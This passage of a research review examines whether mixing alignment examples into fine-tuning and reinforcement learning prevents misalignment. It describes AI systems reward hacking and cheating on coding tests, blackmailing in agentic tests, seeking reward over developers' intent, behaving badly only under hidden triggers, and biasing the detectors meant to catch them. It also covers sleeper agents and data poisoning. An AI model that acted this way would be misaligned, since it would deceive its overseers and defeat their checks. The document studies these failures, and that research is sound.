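Fang and colleagues could test the original safety data only for OLMo 2. Its harmful rate was 0.95% without safety data, 0.60% with the original data and 0.50% with generated data. The generated data was evidently an adequate substitute, although OLMo 2 lost too little safety without either for this to be a demanding test. BeaverTails did much worse, as it did in the DataRx experiments. When it supplied a tenth of the examples, it raised Llama 3's harmful rate to 31.6%.

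In one case, adding more generated data made the model less safe. Raising its share from 10% to 30% during training on school mathematics increased Llama 3's harmful rate on one benchmark from 0.9% to 8.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that a large amount of extra data adds noise. Another possible reason is that the supply of corrected answers ran out. Fewer than a tenth of the generated answers were unsafe, so a larger safety set may contain a smaller fraction of corrected answers, which produced most of the benefit.

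### Mixing compared with other defences

The task data in those experiments was harmless, but in emergent misalignment it shows bad conduct, which makes the problem harder. Two studies compared mixing with other ways to stop such conduct from spreading beyond the task. Both deliberately let the model learn the narrow behaviour, which stood in for tasks that are useful in one context and dangerous elsewhere.

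Azarbal and colleagues compared seven methods, including the following:

- mixing alignment examples into the task data, with or without extra weight
- a KL penalty on the alignment examples
- preference training on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, alongside the task
- gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that would change the alignment loss

Gradient projection replaces the task gradient with

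g_task − (g_task · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) · g_align

If g_task is (3, 4) and g_align is (−1, 0), the projected gradient is (0, 4). Its inner product with g_align is zero, so a small step of plain SGD leaves the alignment loss unchanged to first order. The method prevents damage on the alignment examples but doesn't repair earlier damage. Adam rescales the gradient after the projection, so the actual step may still conflict somewhat with g_align.

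In their first experiment, Azarbal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and used about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers as alignment data. They plotted how well the model learned the medical task against how well it behaved on other subjects. Plain mixing made general behaviour slightly worse. Giving the alignment examples more weight improved it, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The KL penalty and preference training offered the best tradeoffs, though neither fully preserved both task learning and general behaviour.

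The same examples may have worked better in a KL penalty because the answers came from another source. Marek and colleagues saw a similar difference when they replayed text that the model had not written. The quality of the examples also mattered. They came from a preference dataset, where a "better" answer may be good only compared with the worse one. A more varied safety dataset worked better when mixed in.

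The second experiment used harmless but one-sided data. Gemma 2B learned to find greatest common divisors, and in some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. The model became better at mathematics but more willing to confirm wrong answers, including ones about capital cities and medicine. The alignment examples showed the assistant correcting mistakes about capitals. Gradient projection gave the best tradeoff, followed by the KL penalty and a similar constraint on hidden states, but results varied widely between the six training runs. Only alignment examples about greatest common divisors stopped the model from agreeing with wrong answers on that subject.

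Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, judged mixing more favourably. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, about code, law, medicine and security, each with 5,400 examples. They took additional examples from a general collection of harmless requests and helpful answers.

They also proposed a rule for selecting those examples. They trained several copies of the model to be misaligned, always on subjects other than the one being tested, and compared their average loss on each candidate, L_mis, with the loss of the original aligned model, L_aligned:

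score = (L_mis − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε)

The small constant ε stops examples with an unusually low L_aligned from dominating. A high score means that an answer is much more probable under the aligned model than under the misaligned ones. Many of the top examples were refusals, and training on them seemed to make the model's answers to ordinary questions less coherent. The final version therefore removed answers with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

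They compared this with three other main defences. The first was a KL penalty on the fine-tuning data itself rather than on separate alignment examples. The second was steering, which adds an "evil" direction to the model's hidden states only during training, so that the parameters don't need to move in that direction to fit the data. The third changed the system prompt during training to tell the model it was an evil assistant, for much the same reason.

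The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four datasets. A fall in the second column is undesirable because it means the defence also prevented the model from learning its task.

| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject | Incoherent answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
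| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| Altered prompt | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| 5% added examples, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| 5% added, ranked by loss gap | 2.3% | 36.4% | 17.0% |
| 5% added, ranked, refusals removed | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

Mixing was the only defence that greatly reduced general misalignment without interfering with the task. The KL penalty also severely impaired learning on one harmless task, algebra in which the usual symbols had swapped meanings. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 30% to 38% accuracy, but the model scored at most 1% with the penalty. The penalty did no harm on questions in Faroese, a language the model barely knew. Steering did no harm on either task, but it stopped the model from learning school mathematics through reinforcement learning.

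Ranking the examples did no better on its own than choosing them at random, and it beat random choice only after Kaczér and colleagues removed the refusals. In the 32-billion-parameter model, general misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 5.2% with random examples, 11.3% with ranked examples and 4.5% with ranked examples that excluded refusals. Each figure comes from one run per dataset, so the small advantage over random choice could be due to chance. Tests with general questions could also miss conditional misalignment.

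Mixing worked here but failed for Azarbal and colleagues. The number of examples can't explain the difference, because 5% of 5,400 is 270, about as many as Azarbal and colleagues used. Kaczér and colleagues drew their examples from a large and varied collection, which may have helped. They also counted an answer as misaligned only if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment, while Azarbal and colleagues counted anything below 80. Mixing may prevent openly malicious answers more reliably than mildly bad ones.

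### When correct behaviour spreads to the wrong setting

The clearest failure of generic safety data involves training examples with nothing wrong in them. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of behaviour that is right in its own setting. In one dataset, the assistant advises researchers to keep their raw data, such as background sounds in wildlife survey recordings. The test questions involved private data, such as smart-home recordings. One fine-tuned model recommended keeping the household's background noise because it could reveal when people were at home.

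The models gave misaligned answers to between 0.2% and 2.4% of the privacy questions before fine-tuning, and to between 12% and 31% afterwards. In a second dataset, the assistant selected animals by sex for breeding. After fine-tuning on it, the models' rate of misaligned answers about gender equality among people rose from at most 3.4% to between 29% and 51%. Bakman and colleagues call this context confusion, which hardly affected scores on broader alignment tests, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss it.

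They then added between 500 and 4,000 general safety examples to the 1,000 examples about research data. Misalignment on the privacy questions stayed high and did not fall steadily as they added more, even when safety examples made up 80% of the mixture. The safety dataset by Bianchi and colleagues did not reliably help either. But about 50 examples of good answers to privacy questions returned the models to their original rates of misalignment. For gender equality, 25 examples on that subject were enough, and for a third dataset, on physical safety, 10 to 50 examples were enough.

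The gradient analysis suggests an explanation. Learning to keep research data probably doesn't make a model worse at refusing to help with crimes, so its loss on generic safety examples stays low and training on them does little to correct the habit. But good answers to privacy questions directly contradict the habit in cases where it does harm.

The models' hidden states fit this account. Before fine-tuning, they were similar for questions about research data and questions about private data, and fine-tuning shifted them in similar directions. Bakman and colleagues applied the average shift from the training questions to a model that had not been fine-tuned, and the model began to give misaligned answers to the test questions. Reducing the similarity during fine-tuning reduced misalignment in most cases. Shared wording was only part of the cause, because the effect persisted after heavy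 paraphrasing.

A language model wrote these datasets specifically to produce the effect, and the 50 corrective examples came from the same set of questions as the test. Real data might cause weaker effects and need more examples to correct them. But Bakman and colleagues found context confusion in an existing instruction dataset too. They selected 391 examples that involved choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if one didn't want a flat tyre. Models trained on these examples were more willing to pick out social groups as unreliable job applicants than models trained on 391 random examples from the same dataset.

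### How much choice matters compared with number

When all the available safety examples are of roughly the right kind, choosing among them helps about as much as adding a modest number of examples. Interpolating between Pham and colleagues' results for random examples suggests that 150 balanced refusals worked about as well as 205 random ones, on both harm score and attack success. A developer with a large, clean dataset could get the same protection by adding more examples from it, until over-refusal became a problem.

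Using more examples does not make up for using the wrong kind. Fifty answers about privacy worked where 4,000 general safety examples failed, and models became less safe as the share of random BeaverTails examples grew. The best kind also depends on the problem. Refusals gave the most protection against harmful requests, but Kaczér and colleagues got better results against emergent misalignment after removing them. The right examples cover cases where fine-tuning would otherwise make the model worse, or where the model already fails.

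This is easier to apply to failures that exist before fine-tuning, which DataRx and GR-SAP find by asking the model to answer candidate prompts. Context confusion appears only after fine-tuning, and it may appear in subjects the training data never mentions. To find it, a developer could fine-tune a trial copy and test it in settings that resemble the new task but call for different behaviour. The developer could then add examples from the settings where the copy fails to the final model's training data.

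## Alignment examples in reinforcement learning

A well-known early use of mixing in reinforcement learning protected a model's skills rather than its alignment. In 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. People ranked the model's answers, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trained the model to give answers with a higher predicted reward. Human judges preferred the new answers, but the model scored below GPT-3 on several standard tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation.

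The researchers responded by adding pretraining text to the updates. The objective, which training maximises, is

J(θ) = E[r(x, y) − β ln(π_θ(y | x)/π_SFT(y | x))] + γ · E[ln π_θ(z)]

The first average runs over prompts x and the model's own answers y. It contains the reward and a KL penalty for moving away from π_SFT, the model after supervised fine-tuning. The second average runs over pretraining texts z and rewards the model for predicting them. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 and γ to 27.8. For each minibatch, they computed both gradients and added them before updating the parameters.

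The pretraining term reduced the drops in performance on all the affected tests. The model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but still trailed it in reading comprehension and translation. Strengthening the KL penalty instead worked less well, and even a penalty a hundred times the usual strength did not fully restore reading comprehension. This is probably because the penalty covered only answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning, while pretraining text covers far more of what the model had learned.

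In InstructGPT, the reward trained the model to behave as intended, and replayed pretraining text preserved its skills. In Olmo 3 and many other recent models, most of the reward comes from mathematics, code and similar tasks, so alignment examples have to preserve the intended behaviour.

### Five per cent beneficial-trait data

OpenAI's experiment with the curcumin conversation tests this most directly. Jagadeesh and colleagues chose fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and openness to correction, and twelve domains, such as health, law and engineering. A language model turned pairs of a trait and a domain into realistic conversations, each with its own grading criteria. The conversations involve competing interests or uncertain facts, so that neither ordinary helpfulness nor a flat refusal earns a good grade.

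Two models started from the same point and received the same amount of reinforcement learning. The baseline trained only on standard data, while the other trained on a mix in which trait data replaced 5% of the standard data (the paper describes the 5% both as a share of the data and as a share of compute). On new conversations of the same kind, the baseline scored 0.41 and the trait model scored 0.61.

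The researchers then ran 53 tests that other people had built, on topics including deception, cheating on coding tasks, harmful advice and health. They also trained a model with only health conversations in that 5% of the training data, and tested it on subjects other than health.

| Trait data | Tests | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average change (points) |
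|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

The health-only result is more surprising. On coding tasks that are impossible to solve honestly, the score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40, although none of the trait conversations were about code. In the reverse control, a model whose trait data left out health and science improved on health and mental health tests about as much as the model trained on all twelve domains.

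Another control used the same conversations but graded the answers for general helpfulness and instruction following. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the trait model improved on seven. The gains therefore came from the grading, since adding morally difficult prompts to the batch had no measurable effect by itself.

Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at prompts that neither model refused, the trait model still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

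The trait model might also have become better at recognising tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real ChatGPT-style traffic, where this should matter less, and the trait model did better on 14 of them. But the average gain across those 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The tests differ in many ways, so this gap doesn't prove that the model was recognising them, but 3.6 points is probably the better estimate of the improvement users would notice.

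The paper reports no loss of capability. Scores rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on graduate-level science questions and from 23.4% to 30.5% on software engineering tasks. Gains were smaller on instruction following and larger but noisier on competition mathematics, and neither was statistically significant. It is odd that replacing a twentieth of the training data with conversations about honesty should improve programming by seven points. Less cheating may leave more honest attempts for the reward to reinforce. Part of the difference could also be luck, because the reported error bars reflect variation between test questions, not between training runs.

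### Resistance to harmful prompts and fine-tuning

The trait model was harder to prompt into bad behaviour. When a prompt told the models to act as a careless medical adviser, the baseline's average score on five health tests fell from 0.40 to 0.14, while the trait model's fell from 0.46 to 0.34. A prompt asking for careful medical advice helped both models about equally, so the trait model's smaller drop was not due to ignoring instructions in general.

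Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned the trait model on bad medical advice, with no trait data mixed in. For comparison, they did the same to a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. The table shows how far the scores fell, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Test | Model without reinforcement learning | Model with trait data |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
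| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Following OpenAI's specification | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less beyond medical advice in the trait model. Developers would want this result from alignment training that has to survive later stages. But it may have little to do with the trait data. As Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge, ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model just as resistant, and the fine-tuning comparison doesn't include a model trained that way without the trait data.

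A larger gap is that the main experiments do not compare mixing with a run that places the same trait data in a separate stage, before or after the standard data, with the same grading and compute. The study is therefore strong evidence that rewarding good behaviour in 5% of training improves a model, but hardly any evidence that the 5% has to be spread through the run. The main experiments also do not vary the share, so 1% might have done as well, or 20% much better.

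In an open replication, *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, for 100 steps of 32 prompts each. They reproduced the core results, including better behaviour in domains left out of training and more resistance to harmful prompts, but the effects were much weaker on two other models. They suspect that their synthetic conversations were not good enough to teach these models much, and that newer models had less room to improve. If they are right, the benefit of a 5% share depends on how often the model still fails on the examples in it, as it did in the fine-tuning experiments with DataRx and GR-SAP.

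One narrower task required mixing within reinforcement learning. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find bad behaviour that the researchers had planted in them. If every target has planted behaviour, an auditor can earn rewards by always reporting a problem. Rosu and Wang therefore planted nothing in half of the targets in each batch, and found that they needed such targets to keep false alarms rare. The trained auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the much larger Claude Opus 4.6. A separate final stage using only targets with nothing planted would probably be a poor alternative, because it would reward the auditor for never reporting anything.

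### All domains at once or one after another

Developers of large models have made opposite choices about whether to mix domains in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's report on V3.2, from December 2025, describes a single stage that combines reasoning, agentic tasks and training on human preferences, partly to avoid catastrophic forgetting. Nvidia's report on Nemotron-Cascade, from the same month, describes training on one domain at a time, starting with human preferences and then moving to instruction following, mathematics, code and software engineering. Later stages rarely lowered the scores from earlier ones and sometimes raised them.

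Nvidia's reason for separate stages was largely practical. They avoid the delays of mixed steps and allow different settings for each domain.

Neither report shows which order is better. DeepSeek presents its choice as a design decision, not as the result of a controlled comparison. Nvidia's evidence is mainly that scores held up from stage to stage, which doesn't show how a joint run on the same data would have scored. Still, Nemotron-Cascade is a counterexample to the idea that sequential training must cause serious forgetting. Similarly, Olmo 3's safety scores rose during a reinforcement learning stage with no safety category.

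Reinforcement learning may change a model's existing behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does, because the model trains on its own answers. Fine-tuning can push a model towards text it would never have written, while reinforcement learning mostly shifts probability among answers the model already gives. But this protection fails if the reward favours bad conduct. A maths stage does little to encourage dishonesty, but a coding stage strongly encourages it if the tests are easy to cheat.

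The speed of switching between domains may also matter. In a small experiment, researchers trained transformers on linear regression problems and kept changing the set of problems during training. Some networks learned a general method that handled both old and new problems. Others memorised the current set and overwrote it when the set changed, which was more likely when the changes were slow. Training in long stages changes the data slowly, so this result modestly favours mixing or rapid alternation. However, one general method solves every linear regression problem, and there may be no comparable method for both being honest and passing a badly written test.

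### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A model can also learn a single unintended strategy that works in every domain. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, at fixed compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what the grader will reward and does that.

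A simple calculation shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either with a local trick that works only there or with reward-seeking, which works everywhere. Reward-seeking starts out 10,000 times rarer than each local trick. Training lasts 20 steps, and each step doubles the odds of every strategy that earns reward in that step's environment.

With one environment, both strategies double 20 times, so reward-seeking stays 10,000 times rarer. If the same compute is split across two environments, with ten steps in each, every local trick doubles ten times but reward-seeking still doubles 20 times, so reward-seeking ends up only about ten times rarer. Split across four environments, it becomes about three times as common as the local tricks, and across 20 environments, about 50 times as common.

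The calculation favors the general strategy by assuming that reward-seeking gets as much reward as a local trick and that learning it in one environment strengthens it fully in all the others. Real training also reinforces only what the model happens to try, so a strategy that starts out very rare may never become common. *Physics of RL* finds a similar tradeoff in a toy model. If reward-seeking starts out rarer, enough extra variety can still make it dominate, and the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes the same case without the mathematics, arguing that widely applicable patterns of thought are reinforced in more circumstances.

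Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. The study used synthetic documents to teach each version that its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo's reinforcement learning may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, but neither study tested variety directly.

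Training on a variety of environments is different from mixing them within batches. The order of the steps does not affect the result of the doubling calculation, so a model that trains on 20 environments in turn ends up with the same odds as one that trains on them in shuffled order, unless it forgets something along the way. The prediction therefore depends on how many kinds of task a developer uses, and it gives no particular reason to keep alignment examples in a separate block.

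The second implication is that mixing in alignment tasks from many domains can reinforce reward-seeking as well as honesty. These tasks should strengthen honesty because it is also a strategy that applies everywhere, but a reward-seeking model does well on them too, since it behaves honestly whenever the grader rewards honesty. The two strategies earn different rewards in the rest of the batch. Suppose that honesty earns extra reward in the 5% of tasks that are alignment examples, but loses the same amount per task in another 10% because their graders can be fooled. Honesty then loses reward overall, while reward-seeking gains in both groups. A developer might do more good by repairing those graders than by doubling the share of alignment examples.

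The trait model's lower rate of cheating on code is encouraging, since we would expect a pure reward-seeker to cheat when cheating earns more reward. But a model could also cheat less because it has learned that graders in its training often look for honesty. Repeating the test by Højmark and colleagues on a model trained with trait data would help distinguish these explanations.

### Whether capability training determines behaviour

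Some alignment researchers suspect that the training that gives a model its capabilities also largely determines how it behaves. They point out that a developer could train almost any model to write that it is harmless, and the model might learn only to write that sentence in that situation. If a perfect reward had shaped everything the model could do, good conduct would be part of its skills. They usually compare this to upbringing, since a childhood in a devout family often changes a person's conduct and a single ethics class rarely does.

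This hypothesis differs from a claim about the share p. A family also spends many more hours on morality than a school does, but under this hypothesis the hours are not the main factor. When a model pursues a goal over a long task, it relies on habits it formed while learning to complete such tasks. Separate alignment training might never change those habits.

OpenAI's study fits this view, since training on alignment documents made no clear difference to agentic behaviour. The health-only experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a strong version of it. Health conversations made up 5% of training and can't have supplied much of the model's coding ability, yet they made it cheat less when coding. A weaker form of the hypothesis could still hold, since those conversations were part of the same reinforcement learning stage that improved the model's skills. Training on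 them in a separate stage would also test this.

One reply is that how closely training resembles deployment matters more than where the model's capabilities come from. Writing lines on a blackboard teaches conduct poorly because it looks nothing like the situations in which the conduct matters, but developers can often train a model in settings close to its actual work. The experiments on context confusion are consistent with this reply, as is Claude 4's blackmail in agentic tests after alignment training that was mostly chat. The health-only result is again the exception, since it suggests that some traits carry over to very different tasks when training rewards them, even if particular bad habits need closely matched examples.

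Resemblance to training tasks is also hard to judge for the cases that worry people most. No current training task looks much like managing thousands of copies of oneself in a data centre with little supervision. Coding tasks don't put human control at stake, so even a flawless grader for them would not test how a model behaves when it is.

Another reply holds that careful alignment training before and after capability training could be enough, because a model with good motives can use its new skills to serve them. The mathematics of reinforcement learning offers some support for doing alignment training beforehand. When two ways of solving a task earn the same reward, training tends to amplify whichever one the model already uses more. Suppose a model solves a task honestly 30% of the time, carelessly 10% of the time, and fails otherwise, and both solutions earn full reward. If training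 adjusts a separate score for each option by following the average gradient, then by the time the model fails only 1% of the time, it is honest 95% of the time and careless 4%, so the ratio of honest to careless solutions has risen from 3 to 1 to about 24 to 1.

Early alignment training could therefore have a lasting effect even if the capability stage includes no alignment examples. The same amplification would also entrench a bad habit that was slightly more common at the start. If careless behavior receives more reward than honest behavior, amplification does not preserve the honest behavior, because the reward then works against the original preference.

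There is less evidence that alignment training afterwards can repair what remains. Minder and colleagues restored refusals with safety examples, but they mixed these into the later fine-tuning. Safety training afterwards failed on the sleeper agents. No experiment described here compares alignment training at the start and end with spreading the same examples throughout.

### Repeated correction and drift

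Developers also have to notice a failure before they can correct it. Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal explore what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis, which holds that an aligned AI system will generally become misaligned after enough successive changes, even if developers keep selecting for alignment, as long as their measures of it are fixed and unreliable. Failures that developers can't see survive each round of changes and accumulate.

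In one simulation, 10,000 agents had different probabilities of drifting and of being caught. Alignment declined, but only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, because selection removed the agents that drifted fastest. When few of the initial agents were slow to drift, misalignment had more time to become undetectable, and the outcome was much worse.

A second simulation used gradient descent on a model with four parameters, one of which biased the detector of misalignment. Each correction reduced the misalignment a little and also made the detector slightly more lenient. A simpler version shows how the two effects compare. Let m be the true misalignment and b the bias, and let training minimise the visible part:

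½(m − s · b)²

Here s measures how easily training can shift the detector. Starting from b = 0, gradient descent brings the visible part to zero but leaves a fraction s²/(1 + s²) of the original misalignment hidden. That fraction is one half when s is 1 and about 1% when s is 0.1.

When new drift follows, the same fraction of it stays hidden, so the hidden misalignment depends on the total drift that training has to correct. Correcting the drift in thousands of small steps, as in mixed training, leaves as much hidden as correcting it in a few large ones. In this simple model, mixing helps only if it reduces the total drift. Better graders help by lowering s. In the original simulation, the model also stayed aligned if distorting the detector was penalized heavily enough, as it might be if the detector relied on features that the model needs for its work.

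Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero produced mostly benign reasoning even though it received no training in honesty or harmlessness. Their own experiment was inconclusive. Further fine-tuning caused little drift in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but misalignment in GPT-4o mini rose and then fell.

In a reply to the essay, a reader objected that random damage to fine-tuning should return a model towards the behaviour of its base model, which may be erratic but is unlikely to serve a consistent bad goal. If reinforcement learning on tasks produces a model that consistently cheats, the cause is the reward, and calling it drift is misleading. The distinction affects how much alignment data a developer needs. Occasional examples can repair random damage, but a grader that rewards cheating pushes the model towards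 cheating at every step, so the alignment examples in the batch have to outweigh that push throughout training.

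## When a model trained on a mixture behaves well only in some contexts

Shuffling spreads alignment examples evenly through training time, but not across kinds of prompt. If 20% of a fine-tuning set is coding requests with harmful answers, 80% is ordinary chat with good answers, and each answer is simplified to a single choice between bad and good conduct, then a model with the same probability of behaving badly on every prompt does best when that probability is 20%, which gives an average loss of 0.50. A model that behaves badly on coding prompts and well on all others has a loss of zero. Gradient descent therefore favours distinguishing the two kinds of prompt, and the model can learn the difference from every shuffled batch because each contains both kinds.

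The data don't determine which difference between the harmful examples and the others the model will use. *ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) splits a prompt into the situation the user describes and the request itself. If all the harmful examples give bad security advice, two rules fit the mixture equally well. The model can give bad advice when someone asks about security, or behave badly whenever security comes up, whatever the request. The second rule relies on a spurious correlation, because the mention of security accompanies the bad answers in training but isn't the reason for them. This rule produces conditional misalignment, which test questions that never mention security would not reveal.

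### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, reused the insecure code that had produced emergent misalignment in 2025. They mixed it in different proportions with helpful answers to ordinary chat requests and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each. One version of the test added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. That prompt contains no request for bad conduct, but it resembles the code data.

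| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, plain questions | GPT-4o, coding prompt | GPT-4.1, plain questions | GPT-4.1, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On the plain questions, a small amount of chat data seemed to eliminate the bad behaviour. The coding prompt brought it back, and it was as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment. Other reminders of code, such as a note that the user was a Python programmer, had a similar effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When the researchers replaced the code with bad security advice, its misalignment rose when it was asked to explain things to a complete beginner, a request few developers would think to test.

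Chat and code look very different, which might make them easy to separate. Dubiński and colleagues therefore built a second dataset of 6,000 recipes, in which fish and seafood dishes were poisonous and all other dishes were safe. When GPT-4o was trained on a mixture with 20% poisonous recipes, it gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, some answers were misaligned, for example 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% when the user wanted to make money in the maritime industry. The model used the one feature that distinguished the harmful recipes, even though all the recipes shared a format.

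### Mixing compared with benign data afterwards

In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on up to 10,000 examples of the same chat data. After all 10,000, the model's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on plain questions and 0.41% with the coding prompt. GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 0%, so some conditional misalignment remained, but far less than the 22.3% after mixed training with 20% insecure code.

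This comparison favours sequential training, although the two experiments did not match the number of examples or steps. A likely reason is that a mixed run keeps reinforcing the link between code and bad conduct until its last batch. The chat stage of a sequential run does not reinforce that link, and its general training towards good answers seems to weaken the link even on prompts that resemble code.

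The opposite order, with alignment training first and bad data last, gives a much worse result. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which was already aligned, on insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on ordinary questions and 65% of the time when the prompts resembled code. Mixing the good and bad data removes most of the misalignment on ordinary questions but leaves much of it on prompts that resemble code, while benign data at the end greatly reduces both. A developer who can't tell which stage contains the bad data would therefore have a reason to finish with alignment examples, even after mixing them in throughout. That final stage may not be enough, however, since ordinary safety training did not remove the sleeper agents' triggered behaviour.

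### Clean data that strengthens a hidden behaviour

Adding benign data can also teach a model a conditional behaviour that the bad data alone would not. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. The researchers trained a second copy on 5,000 of these "poisoned" lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 "clean" lists, which the ordinary model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

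This experiment depends on subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it, but the effect also appeared without this kind of learning. In one test, Qwen3-8B learned to give Michael outdated bird names and other users current ones, and then answered Michael's unrelated questions like someone from the 19th century. In another, a small image classifier learned to read some digits as sevens when they had a white patch, and then made the same mistake on digits that were never mislabelled in training.

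The test most relevant to alignment used examples of reward hacking, satisfying the grader without doing the task properly. Each example had an inoculation prompt, an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour, used during training so that the model will not show that behaviour without the instruction.

| Behaviour and its cue | Poisoned examples only | With clean examples |
|---|---|---|
| German answers, prompt mentions Michael | 0% | 72.0% |
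| 19th-century persona, prompt mentions Michael | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers, inoculation prompt present | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Digit read as a seven, white patch present | 9.8% | 60.5% |

In the reward-hacking experiment, the training set always had 970 examples, so only about 194 poisoned examples produced the higher rate. Under an ordinary assistant prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time, close to the rate before training. Extra training steps don't explain the German result either, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German.

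### A regression with two features

A linear model with two features shows how this can happen. Let the task (continuing a list of numbers, for example) have size 2 and the trigger (the name Michael) have size 1. In the poisoned data they always occur together, and the correct output is 1, meaning the full trait. The weights must then satisfy

2w_task + w_trigger = 1

Many pairs of weights fit the training data. Gradient descent from zero moves the weights in the ratio 2 to 1 and stops at (0.4, 0.2), the solution with the smallest norm. The task then contributes 0.8 of the output and the trigger contributes 0.2, so the output is only 0.2 on a chat prompt that contains the trigger but not the task.

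Clean examples contain the task without the trigger and have an output of 0, so w_task must be 0. The only weights that fit both kinds of data are (0, 1), so the trigger's effect rises from 0.2 to 1. The clean data has moved the trait entirely from the ordinary task to the trigger.

Clarke and colleagues use a version with a penalty λ that keeps the weights small. It predicts that a chat prompt with the trigger will show this fraction of the trait:

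L = 1/(1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q · n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants are a = λ/φ² and c = λ/s², where φ is the size of the task feature and s is the size of the trigger. With φ = 2 and s = 1, as the penalty shrinks to zero, L approaches 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 without clean data and 1 with matching clean data, in agreement with the simple calculation.

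Clarke and colleagues chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 as an illustration, which makes the task feature about 5.5 times as strong as the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. Unlimited clean data would raise L only to 0.77, because there are too few poisoned examples to overcome the penalty completely.

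The two-parameter model of task and alignment losses works the same way. A small share of alignment examples moved its parameters from (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0), which brought both losses to zero. Suppose the task data teaches bad conduct, θ₁ is the effect of a trigger and θ₂ is a general tendency to misbehave. The same movement then removes the general tendency but doubles the effect of the trigger, even though both losses are zero. Slack allows a model to fit both kinds of data, and one way to do so is to misbehave only under a hidden condition.

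### How well the explanation fits

Measurements inside the network support the regression account. An explicit instruction to speak German shifts the hidden states by a length of 736, and Clarke and colleagues measured how far training moved each student's hidden states in that direction. Training on poisoned lists alone moved them slightly for every name, by 100 when the prompt contained Michael and by 51 when it contained other names. Training on the mixture moved them by 600 for Michael and hardly at all for other names.

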